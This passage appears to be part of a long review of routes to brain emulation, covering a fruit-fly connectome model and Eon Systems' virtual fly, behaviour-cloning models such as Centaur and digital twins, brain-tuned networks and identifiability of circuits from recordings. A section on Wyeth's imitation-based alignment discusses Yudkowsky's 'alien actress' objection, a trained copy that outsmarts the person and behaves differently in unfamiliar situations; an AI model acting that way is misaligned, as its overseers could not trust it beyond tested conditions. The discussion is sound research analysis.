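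In the main test, Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and observed MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis (feeding tube). When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

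They then used light to switch on 106 types of cell in the feeding region of living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the proboscis lift, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 did too. So 95% of the predictions were correct, but predicting no movement every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. Of all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment.

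The model also predicted that neurons with a receptor called Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not enough to override a strong taste of sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. Earlier work had instead suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt.

Some of the errors have clear causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so stimulating an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. The model therefore missed one inhibitory cell type, called Phantom. It also missed Usnea, which probably depends on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out. The model also has no internal state, such as hunger. As Schons points out, most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the feeding tests, and the model cannot fly, court or learn. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) still classes it as a genuine whole-brain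 model, though of a small nervous system and with highly simplified neurons.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video showing an animation of an active fly brain beside a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. When the body touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads a few of the fly's descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "go forward"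 or "turn". Separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, move the legs. The fly's new position changes what it senses, and the loop starts again. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body.

A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn such commands into steps, and the demonstration includes none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a simple script telling the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk could produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even random signals into plausible steps. The foundation, which works on brain emulation, would instead check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the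 fly has no task to do. Eon acknowledges most of these limitations and says its fly does not prove that wiring alone is enough.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded to the video with an experiment. They connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly's body. They left the worm's network fixed and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for doing well, to train other networks to translate between it and the body. After this training, the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network connected in this way might also make the body walk. Shiu partly agreed, and suggested calling Eon's fly a digital twin or an embodied model.

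Brunton's method may differ from Eon's. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. One reviewer of Brunton's paper, *The digital sphinx*, wanted the team to test its assertion that a random network would do just as well as the worm's. Other reviewers noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking.

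Even so, the experiment shows that trained parts can make up for the wrong brain. This is a difficulty for the low-fidelity route, which trains every part of the model. If a model learned to walk by imitating walking, walking well is no evidence that it has captured anything else about the animal.

The same problem recurred in September 2026, when a new connectome of the male fly's central nervous system led to many demonstrations. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) discusses a virtual fly that plays a rhythm game. Its maker said it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. It also makes little use of visual input. Researchers are also trying to rely more on the wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into the controller that moves the body. *Sensorimotor behavior from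 an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) adds the nerve cord and leaves the wiring untrained, which should make it harder for a trained part to hide the brain model's mistakes.

### The low-fidelity reply to the mapmakers

Supporters of the low-fidelity route can draw a different lesson from Eon's fly, because the brain's wiring did not make it walk and the engineers had to add controllers that had learned from behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves report that inferring what a circuit does from its structure is an unsolved problem, so researchers who map the wiring will need recordings too. The team also reports that data sets with both wiring and activity from the same animal are extremely rare.

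The largest simulation of a human brain shows how little size helps without data. In 2024, according to Schons, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to compute. The team had to extrapolate the connections between neurons from an MRI scan of one author's head, which was far too coarse to show individual cells.

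Small errors may also matter less than the mapmakers fear. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that artificial networks still work after engineers delete some connections or round the weights. Brains evolved to work with noisy parts, so they should tolerate an imperfect copy at least as well. Another reader replied that rounding errors are mostly independent, whereas leaving out a signalling pathway can push the whole brain in one direction. About 100 micrograms of LSD, for example, is enough to change a person's experience completely. A model that lacks a pathway could work well until it meets a situation in which that pathway matters. The first reader thought that researchers would catch an error with an effect as large as LSD's in a small dish of neurons, and that only experiments could show how many such checks are enough.

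### Understand the algorithms

Byrnes wants a connectome as well, but only as a first step towards reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out what each part does and why. The finished program would look like an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with readable learning algorithms and variables with names like "value function". A particular person's memories and beliefs would be stored in huge, unreadable tables of numbers filled in from the scan.

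Byrnes aims all eight of his examples at the alternative, a neuron-by-neuron copy like the one in the 2008 roadmap. Robin Hanson also defends this approach in *The Age of Em*.

Byrnes thinks there is a limit to how much we would need to understand about the brain. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body, so the brain can't have more than perhaps a few thousand distinct working parts. There may be as many odd types of neuron and synapse, so copying them without understanding them might not save any work.

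In one example, a mother's oxytocin neurons fire together every few minutes while her young suckle, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone that makes the milk flow. This is easy to describe, but researchers needed decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells. The neurons fire together even though neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. A computer model reproduced the bursts in 2008. In it, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and some of these chemicals spread to neighbouring cells without passing through a synapse.

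A wiring map would not show that. The researchers also knew what the cells were supposed to do, so they could see when a model failed. Someone simulating an entire brain would lack that knowledge and, Byrnes argues, would be left with a simulation that doesn't match the brain and no idea what is missing.

In another example, an animal tastes something new, feels sick a few hours later and avoids the food from then on. Byrnes cites research by Adaikkan and Rosenblum on neurons in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste. A new taste sets off two chemical processes there within about half an hour. One ends after three hours and the other after eight, which would let the cells connect the sickness with the earlier taste. An experimenter who assumed that neurons respond only to events in the last few seconds would struggle to make sense of the data.

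The milk reflex suits the low-fidelity route well, because a network trained on the pulses only has to learn when they happen. Taste aversion is much harder to model. If a model receives neural activity in 20-millisecond steps, a meal five hours earlier is 900,000 steps back. Many single-neuron recordings don't last that long, and they don't measure the chemical processes that hold the memory in the meantime.

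The Lo-Fi Uploading group member who replied to Byrnes expected distillation to make such details unnecessary. In this view, someone who captions photographs for a data set is already helping to distil the human visual system, and the distribution of receptor proteins is many levels below the detail the network needs.

For the group's mouse project, the commenter proposed training the virtual mouse in a "mouse matrix", a detailed simulation of the laboratory. Researchers would then train another network to predict the virtual mouse's weights from brain scans, and combine the two so that they could use whatever data they had on a new animal. The approach would not strictly require neuroscience, though neuroscience would help them choose a suitable network.

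The commenter acknowledges that training recovers only "some subset" of the structure of the brain's computation. That may not be the subset needed in a new situation, and mathematical results on identifiability suggest when this is likely. Byrnes's worry about missing parts applies here too. If the virtual mouse did something no mouse would do, its builders could collect more data, but they would have no list of parts to check. They would at least know what behaviour they were aiming for, which Byrnes thinks people following the neuron-by-neuron plan would not.

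Another reader in the same discussion doubted that anyone could verify such a copy, because a language model, as in the diary example, can imitate a person's words for a long time without thinking like that person.

### Copy behaviour alone

Some people consider that kind of imitation a promising start. Text, video and records of people's choices already exist in enormous quantities, and collecting more is far cheaper than scanning people's brains. A model will predict the next line of a letter better if it keeps track of what the writer knows and wants. Training on human text should therefore teach it something about human minds, and on this view a language model is already a coarse copy of them.

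The most developed argument for imitation is Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). Wyeth thinks the surest way to get a capable AI that shares a person's goals is to copy that person. Without a sufficiently detailed brain scanner, a program could gradually approach the same result by learning to predict the person's behaviour from observations of it.

The main objection to copying behaviour alone comes from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a program trained this way to an alien actress. To predict everything you will do, she has to be smarter than you. Suppose there are a million equally likely ways you might answer a question. A perfect simulation of you produces one of them each time it runs. But training scores a program on the probability it assigned to your actual answer, and the simulation would have to run millions of times to estimate that.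 A program that calculates the probability directly would score better, but it would have an ability you don't. It might match you perfectly in familiar situations and behave quite differently in others.

Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks it also suggests a solution. If the program knows enough to make a person's next action almost certain, a single run of the simulation is enough, and the actress has no advantage. So Wyeth would give the program neural and other biological measurements, which make the action much easier to predict. The program might then simply read off a choice the brain has already made, so the trainers would gradually switch to older measurements, perhaps from a second before the action and later from a minute before. They would also train the network from scratch, so that it doesn't start out smarter than the person.

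This works only if the measurements capture everything in the outside world that affects the person. Otherwise the program also has to learn to predict the outside world. Wyeth calls this the biggest obstacle and suggests training in a very carefully constructed environment. The best case for copying behaviour therefore needs both brain recordings and a controlled laboratory.

Some of Wyeth's readers thought behaviour would be enough. One was working with friends on "sideloading" (giving a language model a very long prompt about one person) and found the results surprisingly good for the effort. Another was convinced that existing language models could already emulate someone to some degree, given enough conversations, diaries and photo albums. Wyeth warned that fine-tuning a large language model was unlikely to produce a copy that generalises properly, and that prompting one would be worse.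 Schons doesn't count language models as brain simulators, because they complete sentences as people do but by other means, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers or flapping wings.

The sharpest exchange in the comments was about distribution shift, which a sceptical reader called a notorious problem in machine learning. The reader had not heard of much progress on it, in theory or in practice. Wyeth replied that networks were rapidly getting better at generalising and that theorists were beginning to understand why, largely thanks to singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to studying which solutions a network reaches during training. When the reader asked for references, Wyeth pointed to some related work but admitted having made little progress so far on the theory that the plan needs. That theory has to cover a network that copies a person whose responses keep changing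 because the person is also learning.

Wyeth also mentions that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argued that imitation learning is probably safe, but that Cohen and others were more pessimistic about generalisation in a later paper. The sceptic seems to have the stronger argument, because steady improvement on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a copy of a person will generalise to situations the person never faced.

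Another reader pointed out that when researchers record someone's behaviour in different circumstances, the person's brain state changes along with the circumstances, and the researchers usually can't see it. Nobody knows how much more data a model built from behaviour alone would need to compensate.

Supporters of brain recordings would say that recordings can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. For example, a man who has ordered soup on every cold day for a year may like warm food in cold weather, or he may be responding to a discount the café offers on those days. His orders alone don't show which is true, so a model trained only on them may predict the wrong lunch once the discount ends. A brain recording might show that he reacts strongly to the price and hardly at all to the temperature. Researchers would need to compare models trained with and without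 real recordings to find out whether the recordings are clear enough for this.

### The questions in dispute

Behind these arguments are five factual questions on which the low-fidelity camp and its three rivals give different answers.

1. What do brain data add? Those who would copy behaviour alone expect enough text, video and records of choices to do the job. Low-fidelity proponents expect recordings to settle things that behaviour leaves open, and Wyeth wants them to make a person's actions easier to predict.
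2. Is a partial recording enough? Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, and they want researchers to stimulate or silence neurons as well. The Lo-Fi Uploading group thinks that a model can reproduce what a brain does without getting those parameters right.
3. How well do trained models transfer to conditions that were missing from their training? Mapmakers expect copied mechanisms to go on working there and doubt that learned patterns will. Wyeth expects better theory to close the gap.
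4. How much of what a person can do, feel and remember can recordings cover? A detailed enough brain map might contain memories that left no trace in any recording.
5. Does a model stay accurate when it runs freely? Small errors can build up once a model's own outputs determine what it senses next, whichever way its builders made it. Byrnes would expect engineers who understand the parts to have the best chance of finding the cause.

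## Do brain recordings add anything that behaviour lacks?

An hour of brain scanning costs far more than an hour of observing behaviour. Brain recordings are therefore worth collecting only if they give a model information that behavioural data can't, and models trained on behaviour alone have become hard to outperform.

### Predicting choices from other choices

The best-known of these models is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on text. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments. The tasks included playing slot machines with unknown payouts, memorising lists of words and steering a spaceship in search of treasure. The team wrote out each person's session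 as text, trial by trial, and scored the model only on the person's responses. This is behaviour cloning, and the score included no neural activity. The team kept Llama's weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average log probability it gave to people's actual choices. Centaur's average was −0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. The table converts the other results in the same way.

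| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game, new story (flying carpets for spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, where the closest training task had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | None available |

The psychologists' models are formulas for one kind of task, such as a rule for how people revise their expectations after a reward. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments familiar from its training. The margin slightly overstates Centaur's advantage, because Binz and colleagues used the same settings for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such a formula to one person at a time. Centaur also did well in six experiments from outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic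 games. Smaller models did so less consistently.

The team trained Centaur without brain data, then checked whether its internal activity had still become more like a brain's. They used fMRI scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a version of the spaceship game. A simple regression predicted activity in each brain region better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's. In a second data set, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher, and the difference was not statistically significant in any single layer of the network.

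If training on choices alone can make a network match brain activity more closely, recordings have less to add. But such a match is weak evidence about how the network works. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that had only processed text, yet predicted activity in the part of the brain that handles speech sounds. The models were relying on word length, since longer written words tend to have more sounds. When Toneva's team removed the information about word length, the models could no longer predict this activity.

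### What the critics found

Several critics suspected that Centaur relied on a similar shortcut. People in experiments often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model might do well by continuing the pattern without using anything else about the task. Xie and Zhu argued this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They gave the model little more than the earlier choices, and it kept much of its accuracy.

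Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they gave it only the string of past choices, it still beat the psychologists' models on two of the tasks. It beat those models on all four when Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". But Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every case.

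Removing the instructions may not remove much information about the task. In one task, people decide which trees to plant, and the record of each trial describes the tree, the choice and the points that planting it would have earned. A reader could work out the rules from a few such records. The order to answer "J" is a more revealing test, because a person who received it would presumably start pressing J, and a copy of that person should do the same.

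The fullest answer to the shortcut criticism comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, who had not built Centaur. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and took eight of them through 27 experiments, removing more of the text each time. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − L₁) / (ln k − L₀)

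Here k is the number of possible answers, and L₀ and L₁ are the model's average loss (negative log-probability) with the full and reduced text, respectively. With two possible answers, guessing has a loss of 0.69. If the loss rises from 0.44 to 0.48, R is 0.21/0.25, or 0.84.

That is also the average they found after removing the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what people saw and received with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12, and with only the past choices it was −0.26. R would not have fallen this far if the models had relied only on patterns of choice. But the negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, which suggests that the strange wording confused them as well as giving them less information. The exact size of the drop is therefore hard to interpret.

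Oh and Gobet also found, more importantly for emulation, that training on more than ten million choices helped most of the fourteen models little on new tasks. All fourteen beat the best model without this training on experiments like those in Psych-101, but only three did on eighteen new experiments. Larger models transferred better, so the full-size Centaur may do better than these.

A model that predicts the next choice well may still behave poorly when it plays by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, but if it plays the game it may never switch. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama, but when it played, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs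 not at all. The choices it had to predict came from a learning formula, not from people, so this test is less direct than it seems.

In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same game and reported that Centaur's scores and exploration were human-like. The two teams summarised the behaviour differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. In a card-sorting test not included in Psych-101, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

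Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found in further tests that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports "wildly implausible behaviour" after simple changes to an experiment.

On the other side, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that ran fifty experiments on Centaur instead of on people and built theories from the results. The study tested these theories on ten real experiments and found that they could generalise to humans. Centaur is evidently a usable stand-in for people for some purposes.

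Other objections are about explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur performs one task, not 160, because in every experiment it continues a story about somebody taking part in an experiment. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about the alien actress, and it applies to any emulation trained this way. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet offer a theory of the mind, but he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new theories. Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results when *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* went to press.

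### Copies of individual people

Centaur learns about a person only from their earlier choices in the same session. Its training dataset, Psych-101, does not link a person's results across experiments, so a model cannot learn from it what stays the same about a person across situations, which a copy of an individual would have to reproduce.

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected the missing kind of data for *Cross-Centaur*. About 600 people each did up to six of twelve tasks, which took around 36 minutes in all. The team trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their record in another, then tested it with that record, another person's record or none. For choices that involved risk or delay, the model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 45% with the right record, 42% with another person's and 41% with none. For tasks about categories and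 estimates, using another person's record made almost no difference.

Giving the model a stranger's record is a strong control, and it shows that half an hour of behaviour contains some personal information that carries over. The amount is small, though. The model beat a version without the linked data on nine of twelve tasks left out of training, mostly by tiny margins.

Other researchers have tried to copy people from what they say about themselves. In 2024 Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the team divided the copy's accuracy by the person's consistency to get a normalised accuracy. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again and the copy matches them 66% of the time, the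 normalised accuracy is about 0.83.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) also gives a score of 0.83 for these copies on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. A model given only each person's demographic details scored 0.74, so the interviews added 0.09. The copies scored 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions rather than just describe their views.

A second group built Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions on their personality, abilities and preferences. Language models given these answers predicted the same people's answers to held-back questions with 72% accuracy, or 88% when normalised by people's own consistency. These figures imply that the people were about 82% consistent, so a better copy could have gained at most ten percentage points. The first study of these "twins" had no demographic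 baseline.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their digital twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
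| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83, which is why random answers do so well. By this measure, twins given the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given the 14 facts. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. It rose with more personal data, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

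Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. A copy can improve its correlation across questions without capturing anything specific to the person, by predicting preferences that most people share, such as preferring a holiday to a dental appointment. This correlation therefore reflects how well the copy captures the typical mind as well as the individual.

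Peng and colleagues put the answers into the model's prompt instead of retraining it. Wyeth expected prompting to be the worst method, so these results don't set an upper limit on what behavioural data can achieve. They do show that the biggest gap is in individual differences, since models built from behaviour predict people in general fairly well but capture little of what distinguishes one person from another.

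### Why recordings might help

Donoso (2026) argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that a complete record of brain activity would contain everything that a record of actions does, and more, because all voluntary actions start in the brain. Actual recordings are incomplete, but they may still contain something that never shows up in behaviour, such as how strongly a person was tempted by the option they rejected. The argument is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

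Information theory gives a measure of how much a recording could add:

gain = H(a | past) − H(a | past, y)

- a is the person's next action, and "past" is everything the model already has about earlier events and the current situation.
- y is the brain recording.
- H is the average loss of the best possible predictor, given what stands after the bar. It is zero if the action is certain.

Adding a brain recording can't make an ideal predictor worse, because the predictor can ignore a useless recording. The possible improvement is also limited, because loss can't fall below zero. Centaur's average loss on new people was 0.44, so even a perfect view of the brain just before each choice could reduce it by at most 0.44.

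But this formula describes a model that receives the recording as input when it makes a prediction. An emulation has to run without the person, so recordings can help it only during training, by leading it to learn better rules. This is harder to achieve, and a good result from a mind-reading device would not show that it is possible.

With unlimited behaviour from the same conditions, any flexible enough model would eventually learn how often the subject makes each choice, without recordings. In familiar conditions, recordings can therefore only reduce the amount of behaviour a model needs. In new conditions, they might improve a model's predictions in a way that no amount of the old behaviour could, if they reveal which of several possible rules the subject is using.

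Mineault and colleagues call this use of recordings "brain-informed process supervision". The training rewards a network for going through similar internal states to a brain's as well as for reaching the same answer, much as a teacher gives marks for a pupil's working.

A simulation tested the principle with one artificial network as the teacher and another as the student. When trained on labels alone, the student still recognised 45% of images after they had been slightly altered to fool it, a measure called adversarial accuracy. Training it to match the teacher's internal activity as well, a method called representation matching, raised this to 62%. Adversarial training, which includes such altered images among the training examples, reached 68%. Representation matching therefore provided about three-quarters of the improvement that adversarial training did.

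This is the clearest sign that a network can learn something from how answers are produced that it doesn't learn from the answers alone. However, the gain disappeared when the activations were noisy, and brain recordings are always noisy. Averaging over repeats reduces the noise, but showing every picture four times leaves time for only a quarter as many pictures.

The 68% also matters because labels alone are a weak baseline for anyone who wants a robust network. Adversarial training does better without brain data. In experiments with real recordings, too, an easier method might have produced the same improvement.

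### Networks trained on real brain data

Donoso cites experiments from 2010 to 2018 in which brain signals improved models for tasks such as recognising images and controlling robots. Dapello and colleagues later trained image-recognition networks to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. The networks came to resemble human brain activity more closely and made fewer errors on images altered to mislead them. This agrees with the simulation and suggests that noise does not always cancel the gain. But the result concerns one stage of vision, where researchers can show an animal the same pictures repeatedly. Adversarial training also remains the leading defence against altered images.

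Toneva's group works with speech and language, and calls its method brain-tuning. The team records people's brain activity with fMRI while they listen to stories, then further trains an existing speech model so that its internal activity predicts the recordings. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) reports that the tuned models handled the meaning of speech better without losing their basic speech abilities.

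The choice of brain areas seems to matter. The study used recordings from the auditory cortex and from areas that process language later. The researchers expect that recordings from the auditory cortex alone would not have improved the models' grasp of meaning, and that recordings from the language areas alone would have made the models much worse at processing speech. If they are right, an emulation trained on recordings from a few regions might gain some abilities at the expense of others.

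By June 2026, Toneva had reported that brain-tuned models also predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories. Their layers also correspond more closely to the stages of processing in the brain. The main obstacle is that tuning a large model takes more recordings than a single study usually provides, so Toneva's group is trying to pool smaller data sets from different participants.

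These results are encouraging, but they don't compare brain data with behaviour, because people who lie still and listen produce hardly any. The alternatives to brain data here are easily obtained sources of information about meaning, such as more speech or written text. On one measure, similarity to activity in the brain's language areas, the brain-tuned models only did as well as larger speech models that had not been brain-tuned, so the scans gave the same benefit as a bigger model and more ordinary training. That could be useful to engineers, but an emulation needs recordings to provide something that making the model bigger can't.

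One small team tried a task much closer to what AI safety researchers hope to use brain data for. They used fMRI scans of people who had read short stories about harmful or disgusting acts and rated how wrong each act was. The team trained four language models of the BERT family, an older type suited to classification, to predict 1,024 measures of brain activity from the text of each story. They also trained the models on ETHICS, a set of everyday moral questions with agreed answers, and compared them with models trained only on ETHICS.

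Across 450 training runs, the scans produced no consistent improvement. One model gained 2.5 points on the ordinary test questions and 1 point on the harder ones, both within the margin of error. Training on ETHICS alone was the right baseline, but it left little room for improvement on the ordinary questions, where the best model in the project scored 92.3%.

The failure is weaker evidence against brain data than it might seem, because the tuned models matched the scans no better than the originals did, so they had apparently learned little from the recordings. The scanner took a measurement only every two seconds, and for some runs the team reduced the data for a whole story to a single average. The team had also hoped to compare the scans with ratings that the same people gave by pressing a button. That experiment would have most directly tested what brain data adds to behaviour, but the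 team did not run it.

### A fair comparison

To settle the question, researchers would need brain activity and behaviour from the same people in the same sessions. Suppose they record 40 people for 20 hours each while they make decisions, solve problems and hold conversations in a scanner. They could then train four copies of the same network, each on different data:

- the behaviour from those 20 hours, including response times and eye movements;
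- the same behaviour together with the brain recordings;
- the same behaviour together with recordings that the researchers have shuffled, so that they belong to the wrong moments;
- as much behaviour as the whole scanning budget would have bought outside the scanner.

The shuffled recordings are needed because an extra training target can sometimes improve a network even if it contains no information. The larger set of behaviour makes the costs equal. If an hour in the scanner costs as much as 20 hours at a laptop, the recordings should be compared with 400 hours of behaviour per person, or with the behaviour of many more people.

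The researchers would then test all four networks on tasks that were not in the training sessions, without giving them any brain recordings. They should report both the average probability of the right answer and the correlation across people. They should also give each network the wrong person's data, as Asano and colleagues did, and repeat some of the tests weeks later to measure how consistent the people are.

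The two comparisons could favour different methods. Researchers who want to model the typical mind can always recruit more volunteers, so the comparison at equal cost matters most. If they want to copy a particular person, they have only that person's time to work with, and few people would agree to four hundred hours, which is ten weeks of full-time work. Recordings would then be worthwhile if they provided more information per hour, even at a much higher price.

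The Stanford Digital Brain Project's shared data could provide much of what is needed to test whether brain recordings add anything to behaviour. Other researchers could compare models trained with and without the imaging at equal recording time. To compare them at equal cost, someone would still have to collect the additional behavioural data.

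## Does a partial recording determine the system behind it?

Recordings that improve a model may still fit several different brains. A system is *identifiable* from a certain kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would distinguish it from every alternative. If two systems have the same probability of producing each possible recording, more recordings of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

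### Two circuits with the same recordings

Suppose researchers record two neurons, A and B, and find that B always fires one step after A and never at any other time. At least two circuits would explain this.

- **System 1:** A fires at random on 10% of time steps, and each time it makes B fire one step later.
- **System 2:** A has no effect on B. A third neuron, C, which nobody records, fires at random on 10% of time steps. It makes A fire at once and B one step later.

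| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (system 2 only, unrecorded) | fires | – | fires | fires | – | – |
| A | fires | – | fires | fires | – | – |
| B | – | fires | – | fires | fires | – |

A network trained on either system learns to predict B from what A did one step earlier. Its predictions are always correct, including on held-out recordings.

Now the researchers use flashes of light to make A fire at random moments. In system 1, B responds to every flash. In system 2, B fires only if C fires at the same moment as the flash, which is 10% of the time. The trained network predicts a response to every flash, so it is wrong for 90% of flashes in system 2.

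If the goal is only to get the right outputs, a model with the wrong circuit is good enough as long as A and C always fire together. It can fail when one fires without the other, for example because a drug acts on A alone or a new sound reaches A by another route.

A fires exactly when C does, so recording A also reveals C's activity. The researchers can work out what every neuron is doing at every moment and still not know whether A or C drives B.

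### Recording every neuron may not be enough

Real neurons rarely match each other so perfectly. If C sometimes fired without A, researchers who recorded all three would see B follow C even when A was silent, and could rule out a connection from A to B. Statistical methods for inferring wiring from activity rely on cases like this.

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, used simulated networks with known wiring to test methods that infer connections from activity. The neurons formed a ring, and each had the same pattern of connections to the rest. The networks differed only in connection strength. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) compares the weakly connected networks to sensory circuits and the strongly connected ones to memory circuits.

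In the strongly connected networks, many different methods inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. These errors remained even with unlimited data from every cell, because the methods assumed slightly different equations from the ones the network followed. Any model of a real brain will have some mismatch of this kind. Das and Fiete suggest pushing the circuit far from its usual state with a simple input that suppresses activity. With enough data from that state, plain correlations might reveal the wiring better than sophisticated methods do with ordinary activity.

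Real brains may well be in the difficult range. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* describes a network model that matched experimental recordings only when its internal connections were strong, with a "recurrency" of about 0.82. At a recurrency of 0.1, the model could still match some statistics of the recordings if the researchers added outside input, but not all. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that unrecorded activity also biases estimates of how neurons affect each other, especially when those effects are strong, although a method that favours fewer connections can reduce the bias.

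### Recording a small sample

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied what happens when most neurons go unrecorded. They simulated two circuits that both keep a running total of an input. One is a *line attractor*, in which a pattern of activity sustains itself, so the total stays the same until new input changes it. The other is a *feedforward chain*, which passes the signal from one pattern of activity to the next. The signal is lost when it reaches the end of the chain.

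The team recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five hidden variables. For both circuits, the model reproduced the recorded activity very well, but it also had a self-sustaining pattern. Its slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. Earlier researchers had taken a ratio of two as a sign of a line attractor.

A chain short enough to work out by hand shows where the mistake comes from. Suppose it has two neurons, and researchers record only the last one. Its activity is z₁, and that of the hidden neuron is z₂:

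τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ + z₂ + noise,  τ dz₂/dt = −z₂ + noise

The model contains only the recorded neuron, with activity x:

τ dx/dt = −x + a x + noise

- τ is the time a neuron's activity takes to fade if nothing renews it.
- a is how strongly the neuron excites itself. In the real chain, no neuron does this, so the true value is 0.

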